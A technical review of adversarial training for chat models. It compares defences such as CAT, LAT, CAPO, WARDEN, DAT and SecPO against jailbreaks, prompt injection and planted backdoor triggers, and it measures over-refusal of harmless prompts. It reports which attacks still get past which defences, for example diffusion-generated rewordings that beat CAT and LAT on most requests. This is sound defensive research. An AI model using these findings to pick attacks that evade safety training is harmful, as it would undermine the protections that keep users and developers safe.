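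6. **The whole frontier.** Train at several strengths, or at least scale the adapter, and plot attack success against over-refusal and answer quality. If there is only enough compute for one comparison, tune the two methods to the same refusal rate on harmless prompts first.

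## Keeping ordinary performance while training

Developers can protect ordinary performance by adjusting the training data, the loss, the perturbation radius or the finished weights. There is little evidence for most of these measures, often only one sentence about preliminary experiments. Some groups also changed two things at once, so it's hard to tell which change helped.

### Ordinary conversations in the training data

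The simplest way to preserve ordinary performance is to train on ordinary conversations alongside the attacked requests. There is no agreed proportion. CAT and R2D2 use seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request, while Hu and colleagues use one.

The data mainly protects behaviour on prompts that resemble it, and R2D2 still refused most harmless commands. Adding harmless prompts that sound dangerous should help more. The circuit-breaker defence, which redirects a model's internal activations when it processes harmful content, includes the XSTest prompts in its training data. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers answered 67.2% of XSTest, slightly more than the original model's 66.0%. Models trained with CAT, LAT and MixAT answered 44% to 46%. Hu and colleagues don't treat the circuit-breaker score as evidence of generalisation, because the model had trained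 on the XSTest prompts. Developers who train on harmless prompts that sound dangerous need a separate set of them for evaluation.

Xhonneux and colleagues warn that training on ordinary data may also shift a model's predictions on unrelated tasks, because the model learns to imitate the answers in the dataset.

### A KL penalty towards the original model

A KL penalty uses ordinary conversations too, but the model learns to match its own earlier predictions instead of the written answers. If $\theta_0$ are the weights before adversarial training and $D$ is a set of ordinary texts, the penalty is

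$$L_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the original model gives three possible next words the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the conversation in the dataset continues with the third. Ordinary training pushes the three logits by −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9, although nothing is wrong with the model. The KL penalty doesn't change the logits while the model's probabilities match the original's. If adversarial training later moves the probabilities to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the penalty pushes the logits by +0.2, 0 and −0.2, back towards the original. The penalty requires an extra forward pass for each conversation. With low-rank adapters, it doesn't require a second copy of the weights, because switching off the adapter restores the original model.

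Two groups preferred the penalty to plain data mixing. Sheshadri and colleagues mixed in plain data for Llama-2 and used the penalty for Llama-3. They report that the penalty generally worked better. With the penalty, LAT lowered Llama-3's MT-Bench score only from 0.839 to 0.829 (on a scale of 0 to 1) and its compliance with harmless requests from 100% to 99.8%. With plain data, Llama-2's compliance fell from 97.6% to 96.2%. Because the models differ, these numbers don't isolate the penalty's effect. Hu and colleagues adopted the penalty after preliminary experiments but did not publish a comparison.

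*MixAT* comes closest to a side-by-side test, as it includes results for LAT on Zephyr-7B with each method. All figures are percentages, and MT-Bench scores are out of 100.

| Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless commands answered | XSTest answered | Harmful requests where at least one attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.2 | 61.4 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| LAT, KL penalty | 55.4 | 62.1 | 95.0 | 93.2 | 97.5 |
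| LAT, plain data | 22.9 | 54.4 | 45.0 | 38.4 | 52.5 |

On these measures the penalty preserved ordinary performance well, but the model stayed almost as easy to attack as before. The run with plain data gained some robustness, but its MMLU score fell below the 25% expected from guessing. I wouldn't call either method better based on these runs, because they trade ordinary performance for robustness to very different degrees. The comparison on Qwen2.5-14B is more favourable to the penalty. LAT with the penalty answered 78.8% of XSTest, and at least one attack succeeded on 75% of harmful requests, compared with 52.4% and 92.5% for CAT with plain data. But the two runs also differ in where they perturb the model, and the LAT model scored about 4 points lower on MMLU.

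The penalty doesn't reliably prevent over-refusal. Hu and colleagues used it in the CAT run where Llama-3's XSTest compliance fell by about 20 points while its MMLU score hardly changed. As with plain data, this is probably because everyday conversations include few prompts that sound dangerous.

### A frozen reference model in place of ordinary data

CAPO uses a frozen copy of the model instead of ordinary conversations. Its loss uses the copy only on harmful requests, so training doesn't directly control how the model answers harmless ones.

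This worked surprisingly well on Phi-3-mini. Xhonneux and colleagues report that, with the chat template on, the CAPO version refused only 2 of the 5,700 MMLU questions, a tenth as many as the CAT version.

CAPO worked less consistently when Zhang and colleagues used it to train three 7-billion-parameter models. The average attack success rate ranged from zero on Llama-2 to 44.1% on Mistral after CAPO, and from 7.5% to 10.6% across the three models after CAT.

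How CAPO sets its target probably explains much of this. The target is only 2 nats above the original model's margin, so if that margin was −6, training stops at −4, where the harmful answer is still more likely. Mistral and Zephyr originally complied with about 80% or more of plain harmful requests, while Llama-2 complied with 2.5%. After CAPO, Mistral still complied with 67.5%. A developer should therefore check that a model already refuses plain harmful requests before relying on CAPO's frozen copy.

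### Loss cut-offs and shorter training

In early experiments, Xhonneux and colleagues found that CAT's away term, which has no minimum, tended to dominate training, and that the affected models stopped answering harmless requests. The toward term caused similar problems. They therefore flatten each loss once it passes a cut-off $c$. If $L'$ is the original loss, the version that matches their description is

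$$L=\begin{cases}L' & \text{if } L'\ge c,\\ 0.999\,c+0.001\,L' & \text{if } L'<c.\end{cases}$$

Below its cut-off, each loss has a gradient a thousandth of the usual size. The cut-off is 0.5 for the toward loss and −5 for the away loss, or −7.5 for Llama-2. If the losses are averages per token, as is usual, the toward loss nearly stops affecting training once the refusal's tokens have a typical probability of $e^{-0.5}\approx61\%$, and the away loss once the harmful answer's tokens fall to $e^{-5}\approx0.7\%$. With a cut-off of −5, a drop in the away loss from −5 to −8 reduces its contribution to the training loss by only 0.003 instead of 3.

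The formula printed in the paper reverses the inequalities, so it flattens losses above $c$. This is probably a misprint, because it would almost switch off the toward term for requests that the model doesn't yet refuse. The appendix describes clamping values below the threshold. It also lists cut-offs of $-\infty$ and 0 for CAPO, which turn the clamping off only if it applies to values below the cut-off.

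Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs in 2026 and say that this improved robustness, but they also switched to the KL penalty and don't report the effect of either change alone. The penalty may have done part of what the cut-offs did. For Qwen2.5-14B, they also weighted the away term at 0.3 and the toward term at 0.7, which is another way to stop the away term from dominating. Removing the cut-offs seems riskier when training on plain data.

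Shorter training is a cruder way to avoid over-training. In *MixAT*, a shortened CAT run on Zephyr kept more of the model's general ability than the full run, scoring 81.5% on ARC-Easy and 57.4 on MT-Bench, compared with 78.2% and 53.7. At least one attack succeeded on 75% of harmful requests after the short run and 67.5% after the full run, a difference of three requests. The short run already over-refused, with XSTest compliance of 45.6%, no better than the full run's 50.0%.

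### WARDEN and the hardest examples

Cut-offs reduce the push from examples that the model already handles. WARDEN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, increases the push from those that it doesn't. Let $P$ give equal weight to every harmful example in a batch, and let $Q$ be any other weighting. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\Big\}.$$

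The inner maximisation finds the weighting that gives the highest average loss. The limit $\rho$ is unrelated to the perturbation radius. Solving this maximisation gives the log-sum-exp loss described earlier, with weights proportional to $e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}$ and $\lambda$ set to the value that minimises that loss.

For four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, with $\kappa=0.1$ and $\rho=0.1$, the solution is $\lambda\approx2.06$, and the hardest example gets 46% of the weight instead of 25%. Raising $\rho$ to 0.5 lowers $\lambda$ to about 0.86 and gives the hardest example 73%.

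One version of WARDEN solves for $\lambda$ at every update, while the other starts at $\lambda=5$ and learns it by gradient descent. Each table cell gives the average attack success rate, then the share of 40 harmless commands the model answered, both in percent.

| Model | Base method | Without WARDEN | Learned λ | Solved λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 7.5 / 90 | 3.9 / 100 | 6.3 / 97.5 |
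| | CAPO | 22.6 / 97.5 | 19.8 / 55 | 12.1 / 47.5 |
| | MixAT | 1.3 / 97.5 | 0 / 100 | – |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 10.0 / 100 | 5.6 / 95 | 5.8 / 95 |
| | CAPO | 44.1 / 97.5 | 38.6 / 95 | 20.6 / 95 |
| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 10.6 / 97.5 | 7.8 / 97.5 | 6.5 / 97.5 |
| | CAPO | 0 / 85 | 0.3 / 97.5 | 0.1 / 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 6.3 / 100 | 0 / 65 | 4.5 / 100 |
| | MixAT | 3.1 / 90 | 1.3 / 100 | – |

WARDEN usually lowered attack success without much effect on compliance with harmless commands. Zhang and colleagues discuss the drop in compliance to 65% on Llama-3, but not the larger drop when WARDEN was combined with CAPO on Zephyr, where the model refused about half of the harmless commands. The larger drop may have occurred because CAPO uses no ordinary data to counter a stronger push towards refusal, although the same combination did not cause such a drop on Mistral.

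It isn't clear that reweighting caused the Llama-3 result. The learning rate for $\lambda$ in that run was 0.00001, and the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is $\rho-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, which has a magnitude of at most about 2 for a batch with eight harmful requests. Over several hundred updates, $\lambda$ can't have moved more than a few hundredths from 5. With $\kappa=0.5$, two examples whose losses differ by 2 therefore get fairly similar weights, 59% and 41%. Two Llama-3 models trained with ordinary CAT already differ a lot. The retrained one is in the table, and a released one had an attack success rate of 1.3% and answered 85% of the harmless commands. Variation between runs may therefore explain much of the change.

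The evidence favors solving for $\lambda$. In an ablation with CAPO on Mistral, the average attack success rate was 53.6% with $\lambda$ fixed at 5, 36.9% with a learned $\lambda$ and 20.6% with a solved one. The fixed version did worse than CAPO without WARDEN. CAPO squares its error, so early losses can be in the hundreds, and a fixed $\lambda$ of 5 would then put nearly all the weight on one example. Solving for $\lambda$ adjusts it to the scale of the losses. The best $\rho$ was about 0.1, and larger values made the model easier to attack.

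### Raising the radius gradually

A schedule can start with clean training and increase the perturbation later. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, tested this on image classifiers. With a final radius $\epsilon$, the radius in epoch $t$ is

$$\epsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1,\\ \epsilon\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2,\\ \epsilon & t\ge T_2.\end{cases}$$

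They trained for 50 epochs with $T_1=12$ and $T_2=37$. Halfway up the ramp, at epoch 24.5, the radius is half its final value.

They developed the schedule after noticing that a fixed radius delays learning on the new task. At a radius of 4/255, validation accuracy began to rise around epoch 10 on Caltech (varied objects), epoch 25 on Cars (car models), and only after epoch 30 on Aircraft (similar-looking aircraft). The table shows results for Swin, an image transformer, at this radius. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a ten-step attack, in percent.

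| Dataset | Fixed radius | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7 / 4.8 | 73.8 / 32.0 |
| Cars | 60.2 / 29.7 | 84.7 / 43.2 |
| Caltech | 80.0 / 57.2 | 85.4 / 56.4 |
| Dogs (breeds) | 61.9 / 26.9 | 72.7 / 24.3 |

The schedule improved clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of six pretrained models and five datasets. Accuracy under attack was lower in nine of them, mostly where fixed-radius training had already worked reasonably well. For pretrained models that were already robust, the schedule still raised clean accuracy but usually made them somewhat less robust.

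Increasing the perturbation radius gradually matters, because when Ngnawé and colleagues switched straight from zero to the full radius, accuracy collapsed and did not recover unless the switch came early. Drawing a random radius each epoch also failed on the harder datasets. A ramp over the whole run, with no clean phase, did nearly as well as the full schedule.

This evidence applies only indirectly to embeddings, because the attacks changed image pixels. The image models also had to learn a new task with a newly added output layer, much as a text classifier does. A chat model can already answer ordinary requests and may lose that ability during training. Ngnawé and colleagues leave both language models and low-rank adapters to future work. There still seem to be no published tests of a radius schedule on embeddings, and Elimadi's 2026 experiments on GPT-2 kept the relative radius fixed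 throughout each run.

The closest evidence from text is *LANE* (2025), which trains a language model to distinguish the senses of a word. Training starts without adversarial examples, and their share then rises linearly with each epoch. This schedule prevented an early collapse and worked better than a fixed share, but it changes how often adversarial examples appear, not the size of a perturbation.

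The learning rate also matters when adding a radius schedule to CAT, because it follows a cosine curve down to zero. Three-quarters of the way through training, it is only about 15% of its peak. If the radius reaches full size at that point, the model may learn too little from the strongest attacks.

### Adjustments after training

Scaling the adapter down after training can recover some ordinary performance without another training run. In *MixAT*'s experiments on Zephyr, attack success fell faster for the MixAT adapter than for the CAT adapter as the scale increased from zero, so a developer can weaken the MixAT adapter further before losing most of its protection. Some ordinary scores improved slightly at scales below 1. Halving the scale halves the change to each weight matrix but not the change in behaviour, so each candidate scale needs its own safety and over-refusal tests. This evidence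 comes from one 7-billion-parameter model.

Developers can also train several times and keep the best run. The three *MixAT* runs whose XSTest compliance ranged from 62.8% to 88.4% were equally robust by the main measure, with at least one attack succeeding on 12.5% of harmful requests in each. Keeping the best run would have raised compliance 13 points above the average, but would have required three times the training compute. Developers should choose the run on one set of harmless prompts and report its score on another, because the highest score is partly luck.

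## Testing against attacks that were not used in training

Embedding-space training never uses a real text attack, so in one sense every text attack is unseen, but some resemble the training perturbation much more than others. A GCG suffix pushes the model towards a fixed harmful answer, as the inner loop does. A natural rewording may move the prompt far outside the region that the inner loop searches, and resisting a prompt injection requires a different behaviour altogether. The evidence for protection is fairly good for attacks that resemble the training perturbation and thin for those that differ most from it.

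### From shifted embeddings to searched suffixes

Xhonneux and colleagues trained versions of Gemma with CAPO, then measured each model's loss on the harmful answer under an embedding attack and under GCG. A higher loss means the model is more robust. Across the models, the two losses had a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075). The researchers conclude that embedding attacks can replace GCG during training, and could also reduce the computation needed to evaluate robustness.

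The p-value suggests that the correlation comes from only four models. For $n$ models with correlation $r$, the usual test computes

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and compares it with a t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. With four models, the two-sided p-value works out to exactly $1-r$. A p-value of 0.0075 then means a correlation of 0.9925, which rounds to the published 0.99. Three models would give a p-value above 0.06, and five would give one below 0.003.

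With four points, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.68 to almost 1. The four models also share a base model and a training method, and probably differ only in radius or in $\beta$. Among such models, stronger training would raise both losses, so the correlation doesn't show that a model with a different defence would resist GCG whenever it resists embedding attacks.

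GCG succeeded less often on all five trained models, which is better evidence of transfer. But resistance to GCG doesn't guarantee resistance to other text attacks, since PAIR still usually broke the CAT version of Mistral. A developer can reasonably use the embedding loss to choose among checkpoints of one model, but should still run text attacks before release.

### Other attack families and implanted triggers

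Casper and colleagues designed their experiments around failures that a developer hasn't foreseen. Each experiment has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a model on poisoned data, which plants eight hidden triggers.
2. Fine-tune it further on clean data, using ordinary adversarial training, LAT, or random noise. The noise goes into the same layer as LAT's perturbation and has the same norm.
3. Measure clean performance, performance on unseen attacks or harmful text, and the response to the triggers.

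If LAT helped only because it disturbs the activations, the noise should work as well.

The image experiment used ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2016, on ImageNet. Four of the triggers were patches of 64 by 64 pixels, and four were natural features that some pictures already contain. Each trigger switched the prediction to a randomly chosen wrong label. The second stage lasted one epoch. The 18 unseen attacks came from a published collection of 20, excluding two that resemble the training attack. Latent adversarial training (LAT) produced every point on the Pareto frontiers, so it beat both noise and ordinary adversarial training.

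To compare the full trade-offs, they measured the area under the curve of robust performance against clean performance. The table shows how much more LAT increased this area than ordinary adversarial training did.

| Experiment | Ordinary adversarial training perturbs | Unseen test | LAT's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Pixels | 18 other attacks | 68% |
| ImageNet | Pixels | Patch triggers | 68% |
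| ImageNet | Pixels | Natural-feature triggers | 1.5% |
| Injury classifier | Embeddings | Human-written attacks | 1.1% |
| Injury classifier | Embeddings | Planted wrong labels | 1.0% |

The 68% is a relative gain in area, not a 68% increase in the number of pictures the model got right. If pixel training improved the area only slightly, a 68% larger improvement could also be slight. This is quite possible, because training against small pixel changes left most checkpoints from most runs less robust to the 18 attacks than the model had been before. The harm isn't inevitable, since some checkpoints did improve and earlier work on the same collection had found that such training can help.

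The injury classifier is DeBERTa-v3-large, a 2021 text model trained to recognise descriptions of people getting hurt. Its "triggers" were eight sentences with the wrong label, each repeated 250 times in the training data, so they are closer to memorised mistakes than to a phrase that causes errors in any text. The unseen attacks were texts people had written to fool this kind of classifier. The score was the chance that the classifier ranks a random text describing an injury above a random text that does not. LAT did best where clean and robust performance were most evenly balanced, but the other two methods supplied some of the points elsewhere on the frontier.

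The drop from 68% on images to about 1% on text doesn't show that the method fails on text, because the two figures come from different comparisons. On text, ordinary adversarial training already perturbs the embeddings, so the 1.1% measures only what LAT adds to embedding-space training, not how much embedding-space training protects by itself. Even this small gain is doubtful, because LAT's layer was chosen using the same attacks it was tested on.

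For text generation, they fine-tuned the 2023 chat model Llama-2-7B on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable texts. They planted each trigger, a keyword such as "alpha" or "bravo" followed by a nonsense sentence, in 25 of the desirable texts. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable texts with each method and measured how unlikely the undesirable texts and the nonsense had become. This tests forgetting rather than resistance to an attacker, and they did not test any jailbreaks.

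The results depended on the dataset. With BeaverTails, a set of harmless and harmful answers, LAT made the model forget harmful text with less damage to its performance on harmless text than embedding-space training did. With Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, the losses on preferred and rejected answers moved together under every method, probably because the two kinds of answer are so similar. LAT removed the triggers better on the Anthropic data, while embedding-space training removed them better on BeaverTails, although both datasets used the same triggers.

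In both experiments, some configurations made the model more likely to produce the planted nonsense than before. This happened with LAT, embedding perturbations and random noise, so the search for a harmful direction can't be the only cause. The effect also depended on when training stopped, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger would have no way to choose a better stopping point.

### Ordinary rewording

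Some models that refuse a harmful request will comply when the user puts it in the past tense or translates it into a rare language. Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training misses such prompts because it starts from too few examples. Let $q$ be the distribution of prompts and harmful answers in natural language, and let $\ell(x,y)$ be the loss after the worst perturbation around the prompt $x$. A developer wants a low value of

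$$R_{\text{pop}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell(x,y)\big],$$

but training minimises the average of $\ell$ over a fixed dataset. A better inner loop finds worse perturbations around each prompt in the dataset. It doesn't help with a phrasing that is far from all of them.

Their remedy, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model to write more prompts. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can predict an answer from a prompt but not easily a prompt from an answer. A diffusion language model starts with hidden tokens and can fill them in anywhere in the text. DAT uses this as follows:

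1. Take a harmful answer from the HarmBench training set and fix it in place.
2. Have the diffusion model LLaDA-8B fill in 1,000 different prompts that could have led to it.
3. Try each prompt on the model that needs protection, and keep the 16 that produce the most harmful responses. Over 100 requests this gives 1,600 prompts.
4. Run embedding-space training on these prompts, with a KL penalty on ordinary conversations.

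The generated prompts are more varied than GCG's and work on other models more often. This suggests that they exploit something many models learn from similar data.

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound. Let $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the average loss when the diffusion model supplies the prompts, and suppose that the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average total variation distance between real and generated prompts for the same answer. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. It is 0 when they match and 1 when they don't overlap. Then

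$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon .$$

With $M=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two risks differ by at most 1. With $\varepsilon=1$, the bound is 10, which is the full range of the loss, so it doesn't restrict the difference.

The bound explains the idea but gives little assurance about the trained models. The paper doesn't measure $\varepsilon$, which may well be close to 1 for distributions over whole prompts. Because of the filter in step 3, the training prompts are not a random sample from the diffusion model. The training loss also has no limit $M$, because the paper removes CAT's cut-offs.

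The next table gives attack success rates in percent on 100 harmful requests. Best-of-N tries 1,000 copies of each request with scrambled words and random capitals, and the plain-request test samples 1,000 answers to the original wording. The diffusion attack uses 1,024 generated prompts. An attack counts as successful if any attempt works. The training for this version of MixAT also included some GCG attacks.

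| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request | Diffusion prompts | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| | CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| | LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| | MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| | Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
| | DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |
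| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 |
| | CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 |
| | MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| | DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 |

In the diffusion column, a naturally worded prompt gets past the older methods, CAT and LAT, for about nine requests in ten on Llama-3, though both stop nearly every other attack. The wording must matter as well as the number of attempts, because 1,000 scrambled copies and 1,000 answers to the plain request almost never worked. But the attack needs few of its prompts to work. If all 1,024 had the same independent chance of success, 0.2% each would be enough to produce the 88% success rate against CAT.

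The same column isn't evidence that DAT generalises, because DAT was trained on prompts from the same generator. On the four other attacks, the average success rate against Llama-3 is 4.5% for DAT and 4.3% for CAT, so DAT does no better than CAT on that model. Against Qwen, the average is 2.0% for DAT, 8.5% for CAT and 1.8% for MixAT. DAT's inner loop took 40 steps on Qwen and CAT's took 20, which may explain part of DAT's advantage over CAT.

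Training on generated prompts without the perturbation protects well against more generated prompts, but best-of-N still succeeds for 88% of requests. Adding the perturbation lowers the best-of-N success rate to zero but raises the diffusion prompts' success rate from 23% to 32%.

Increasing the number of generated prompts per request from one to 16 also lowered the success rate of the diffusion attack, from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective prompts instead gave a success rate of 61%, so a larger dataset isn't enough by itself. The 22% seems to come from the same configuration as the 32% in the table, which suggests that differences of 10 points between runs are normal.

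Hu and colleagues open with past-tense and translated requests but don't test either. Whether DAT protects against them is still unknown.

### Prompt injection

A model facing a prompt injection should continue the user's task and ignore the instruction hidden in the data. Learning to refuse doesn't help, because a refusal also leaves the user's task undone. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried embedding attacks as a way to train for this with less compute, but abandoned them.

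Their starting point was Meta-SecAlign, an existing defence that uses DPO. It takes ordinary tasks, adds an unrelated instruction to the data with a fixed template, and trains the model to prefer the answer to the user's task. They added an inner loop to this training for Llama-3.1-8B:

1. Insert ten trainable vectors into the injected text, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "of".
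2. Adjust the vectors for five or ten steps to make the model more likely to follow the injected instruction.
3. Update the model with DPO on the result.

They tried three positions for the vectors: scattered through the injection, between two sentences, and at the end. The table shows the results in percent. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, GSM8K consists of school math problems, and the AlpacaEval column gives win rates.

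| Training | Steps | Injections that succeeded | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.1 | 46.5 | 82.9 | 23.7 |
| Fixed text only | – | 1.8 | 46.7 | 84.4 | 24.0 |
| Scattered vectors | 5 | 7.0 | 45.3 | 82.6 | 18.3 |
| | 10 | 4.4 | 40.4 | 79.8 | 17.2 |
| Between sentences | 5 | 3.3 | 45.2 | 83.0 | 18.4 |
| | 10 | 2.2 | 25.9 | 69.7 | 16.9 |
| At the end | 5 | 4.4 | 46.7 | 83.5 | 19.6 |
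| | 10 | 2.2 | 38.9 | 80.4 | 17.0 |

All six embedding runs removed most of the vulnerability, but none removed as much as plain DPO on fixed text. Ten steps gave better protection than five in every position, but lowered benchmark scores more. With vectors between sentences, ten steps lowered the MMLU-Pro score by more than 20 points. AlpacaEval scores fell by at least 4 points in every run, even when the exam scores barely changed.

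This negative result is real, but it covers only one model and one loss. The method inserts new vectors without a radius, whereas CAT shifts existing embeddings within one, so CAT might do better or worse. The loss also had no term to protect ordinary performance apart from DPO's pull towards the original model.

The test favoured the fixed-text baseline because its six fixed injection templates were much like the ones in the baseline's training data. When attacks searched for a working injection, the attack success rate against the baseline rose from 1.8% to 85–95%. Chen and colleagues did not run those attacks on the six embedding-trained models, so it is unclear which kind of training resists them better.

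Searching for real text worked much better. They used PAIR to try 240 injections for each training example, then tested the model with three attacks not used in training. Genetic evolves a population of injections, TAP searches through a tree of rewordings, and PISmith trains a separate attacking model with reinforcement learning. The next table gives the attacks' success rates in percent, with up to 800 attempts per example for Genetic and TAP and ten for PISmith.

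| Training | Genetic | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed text | 89.1 | 84.6 | 95.1 |
| DPO on PAIR attacks | 29.2 | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| SecPO on PAIR attacks | 12.3 | 12.2 | 7.0 |

Protection can therefore carry over to unseen attacks on this task when the model is trained on strong attacks found by searching over text. This training took 18 hours on 16 GPUs for a model with 8 billion parameters.

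The SecPO loss differs from DPO only in that the frozen reference model is given the clean input instead of the attacked one. CAPO does the same for a similar reason. None of the six embedding runs used the SecPO loss, so combining an embedding attack with a clean reference is an obvious next experiment.

### Training on statements about character

Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, take the idea of unseen attacks furthest by training on no harmful requests, only 66 short statements like those in personality questionnaires. The model should agree with the 45 that express traits such as cooperation and following rules, and disagree with the 21 that express traits such as malice. LAT perturbs the activations to elicit the opposite reply, and the model learns to give the correct one anyway. Training takes 5 to 10 minutes, compared with 45 to 90 minutes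 for ordinary LAT and 5 to 11 hours for CAT.

The table gives attack success rates and GSM8K accuracy in percent.

| Model | Training | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | TAP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 17 | 27 | 25 | 26 | 75.4 |
| | LAT | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 45.8 |
| | CAT | 1 | 1 | 26 | 19 | 67.7 |
| | Personality statements | 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 73.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 3 | 40 | 15 | 21 | 24.4 |
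| | LAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7.7 |
| | CAT | 9 | 16 | 37 | 34 | 22.4 |
| | Personality statements | 3 | 34 | 11 | 20 | 24.3 |

On Llama-3, the method nearly matches LAT and keeps far more mathematical ability. On Llama-2, it has very little effect. CAT made Llama-2 more vulnerable to every attack in the table except GCG. This conflicts with Xhonneux and colleagues' own results, in which PAIR never succeeded against Llama-2 before or after training.

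Le and colleagues also tested on six other collections of harmful requests, and the average failure rate on Llama-3 fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. They compare this result only with the original model, so it doesn't show that personality statements generalise better than refusal training.

Much of the gain on Llama-3 may come from refusing anything that sounds dangerous. On OR-Bench, the trained model refused 97.3% of harmless prompts, compared with 99.6% after LAT. Le and colleagues call the lower rate better calibration, but a user would see hardly any difference.

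*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports less over-refusal on a newer model. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to disagree with 66 statements, all of them undesirable. Attack success fell to almost zero. The model refused 66% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, compared with 53% for the original model and 99% for LAT. The system prompt used in training said that the model may decline to answer, which could have taught it to refuse. When the researchers removed that sentence and trained again, plain harmful requests still succeeded only 4% of the time.

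The two papers' results differ on how much the content of the statements matters. When Le and colleagues reversed the replies so that the model agreed with the bad traits, most attacks worked better than on the original Llama-3. Merzouk and colleagues found that reversed, shuffled and irrelevant statements could all bring attack success down to 5%, but the models lost much more of their general ability than with the right statements. Latent perturbations can apparently make a model refuse, or damage it until it no longer produces harmful output, whatever the training text is about. The right statements seem to matter mainly for preserving the model's general ability.

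### What a fair test requires

Whether an attack is unseen depends on the method. For example, the diffusion prompts are unseen for CAT but not for DAT, which trains on them. Similarly, a fixed injection template is not unseen for a model trained on fixed injections. A fair comparison needs at least one attack that none of the methods used in training or in choosing a layer or radius. The harmful requests should also be new, because a model can memorise topics.

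The attacker should also adapt, by searching for prompts that work on the finished model and using whatever is known about the defence. In the *SecPO* evaluation, for example, PISmith trains a new attacking model against each defended model, and Genetic and TAP use feedback from the model they are attacking. By contrast, Merzouk and colleagues describe their testing as only partly adaptive. They ran GCG directly on the trained models but didn't build an attack around the self-assessment format that the training relies on.

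An attack's success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 800 attempts succeeds is 98%. Chen and colleagues also attacked Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, while it worked as an agent with tools such as email. Against the version trained with Meta-SecAlign, the Genetic attack succeeded in 78.8% of cases, and half of those successes took 53 attempts or more. A test that stopped at about 53 attempts would have measured a success rate of about 40%.

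An attack that succeeds less often than a plain request is too weak to show that a model is robust. After training on personality statements, Mistral-7B complied with 33% of plain harmful requests, but GCG succeeded only 3% of the time. An attacker can always leave out the suffix that GCG adds, so the model's true vulnerability is at least 33%. To avoid underestimating it, evaluators can count a request as broken if the plain version or any attack works.

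The method for scoring attacks also needs to be checked. The standard rule for the injection test looks for a particular word in the answer, even inside a longer word, such as "cat" in "indicate". Chen and colleagues read 1,024 answers and found that this rule had counted 67 failed attacks as successes. They replaced it with nine votes from three language models, which had to be unanimous, and the results matched their own reading every time.

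## Why training on embeddings can protect against text attacks

Nobody has proved that a chat model trained on shifted embeddings must resist attacks made of real text. The simplest argument for this claim fails, and the method's main theory supports the claim less than the theory's bound suggests. Other explanations are plausible, but no published experiment distinguishes between them.

### The containment argument

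If the ball around each token's embedding contained the embedding of every token an attacker might substitute for it, every substitution would be a shift within the ball. A model that withstood all such shifts would therefore withstand every substitution.

The perturbation balls around token embeddings are far too small to reach the embeddings of unrelated tokens. If two unrelated tokens have embeddings of the same length that are nearly perpendicular, as random vectors with thousands of coordinates are, the distance between them is about $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx1.41$ times that length. This is 14 times the radius of 0.1 that Xhonneux and colleagues give for two of their models. The two embeddings would need a cosine similarity of at least 0.995 to lie within 0.1 lengths of each other.

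Perturbations of an embedding can be too small to turn one token into another, even the closest one. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures the distances between the embeddings of all 30,522 tokens of BERT-tiny, a very small text model. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the closest pair is 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. The perturbations in that work have a radius of only 0.001 to 0.002. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) replaces each perturbed embedding with the token whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it. After one-step attacks with a radius of 0.1 on six tasks, this recovered the original tokens.

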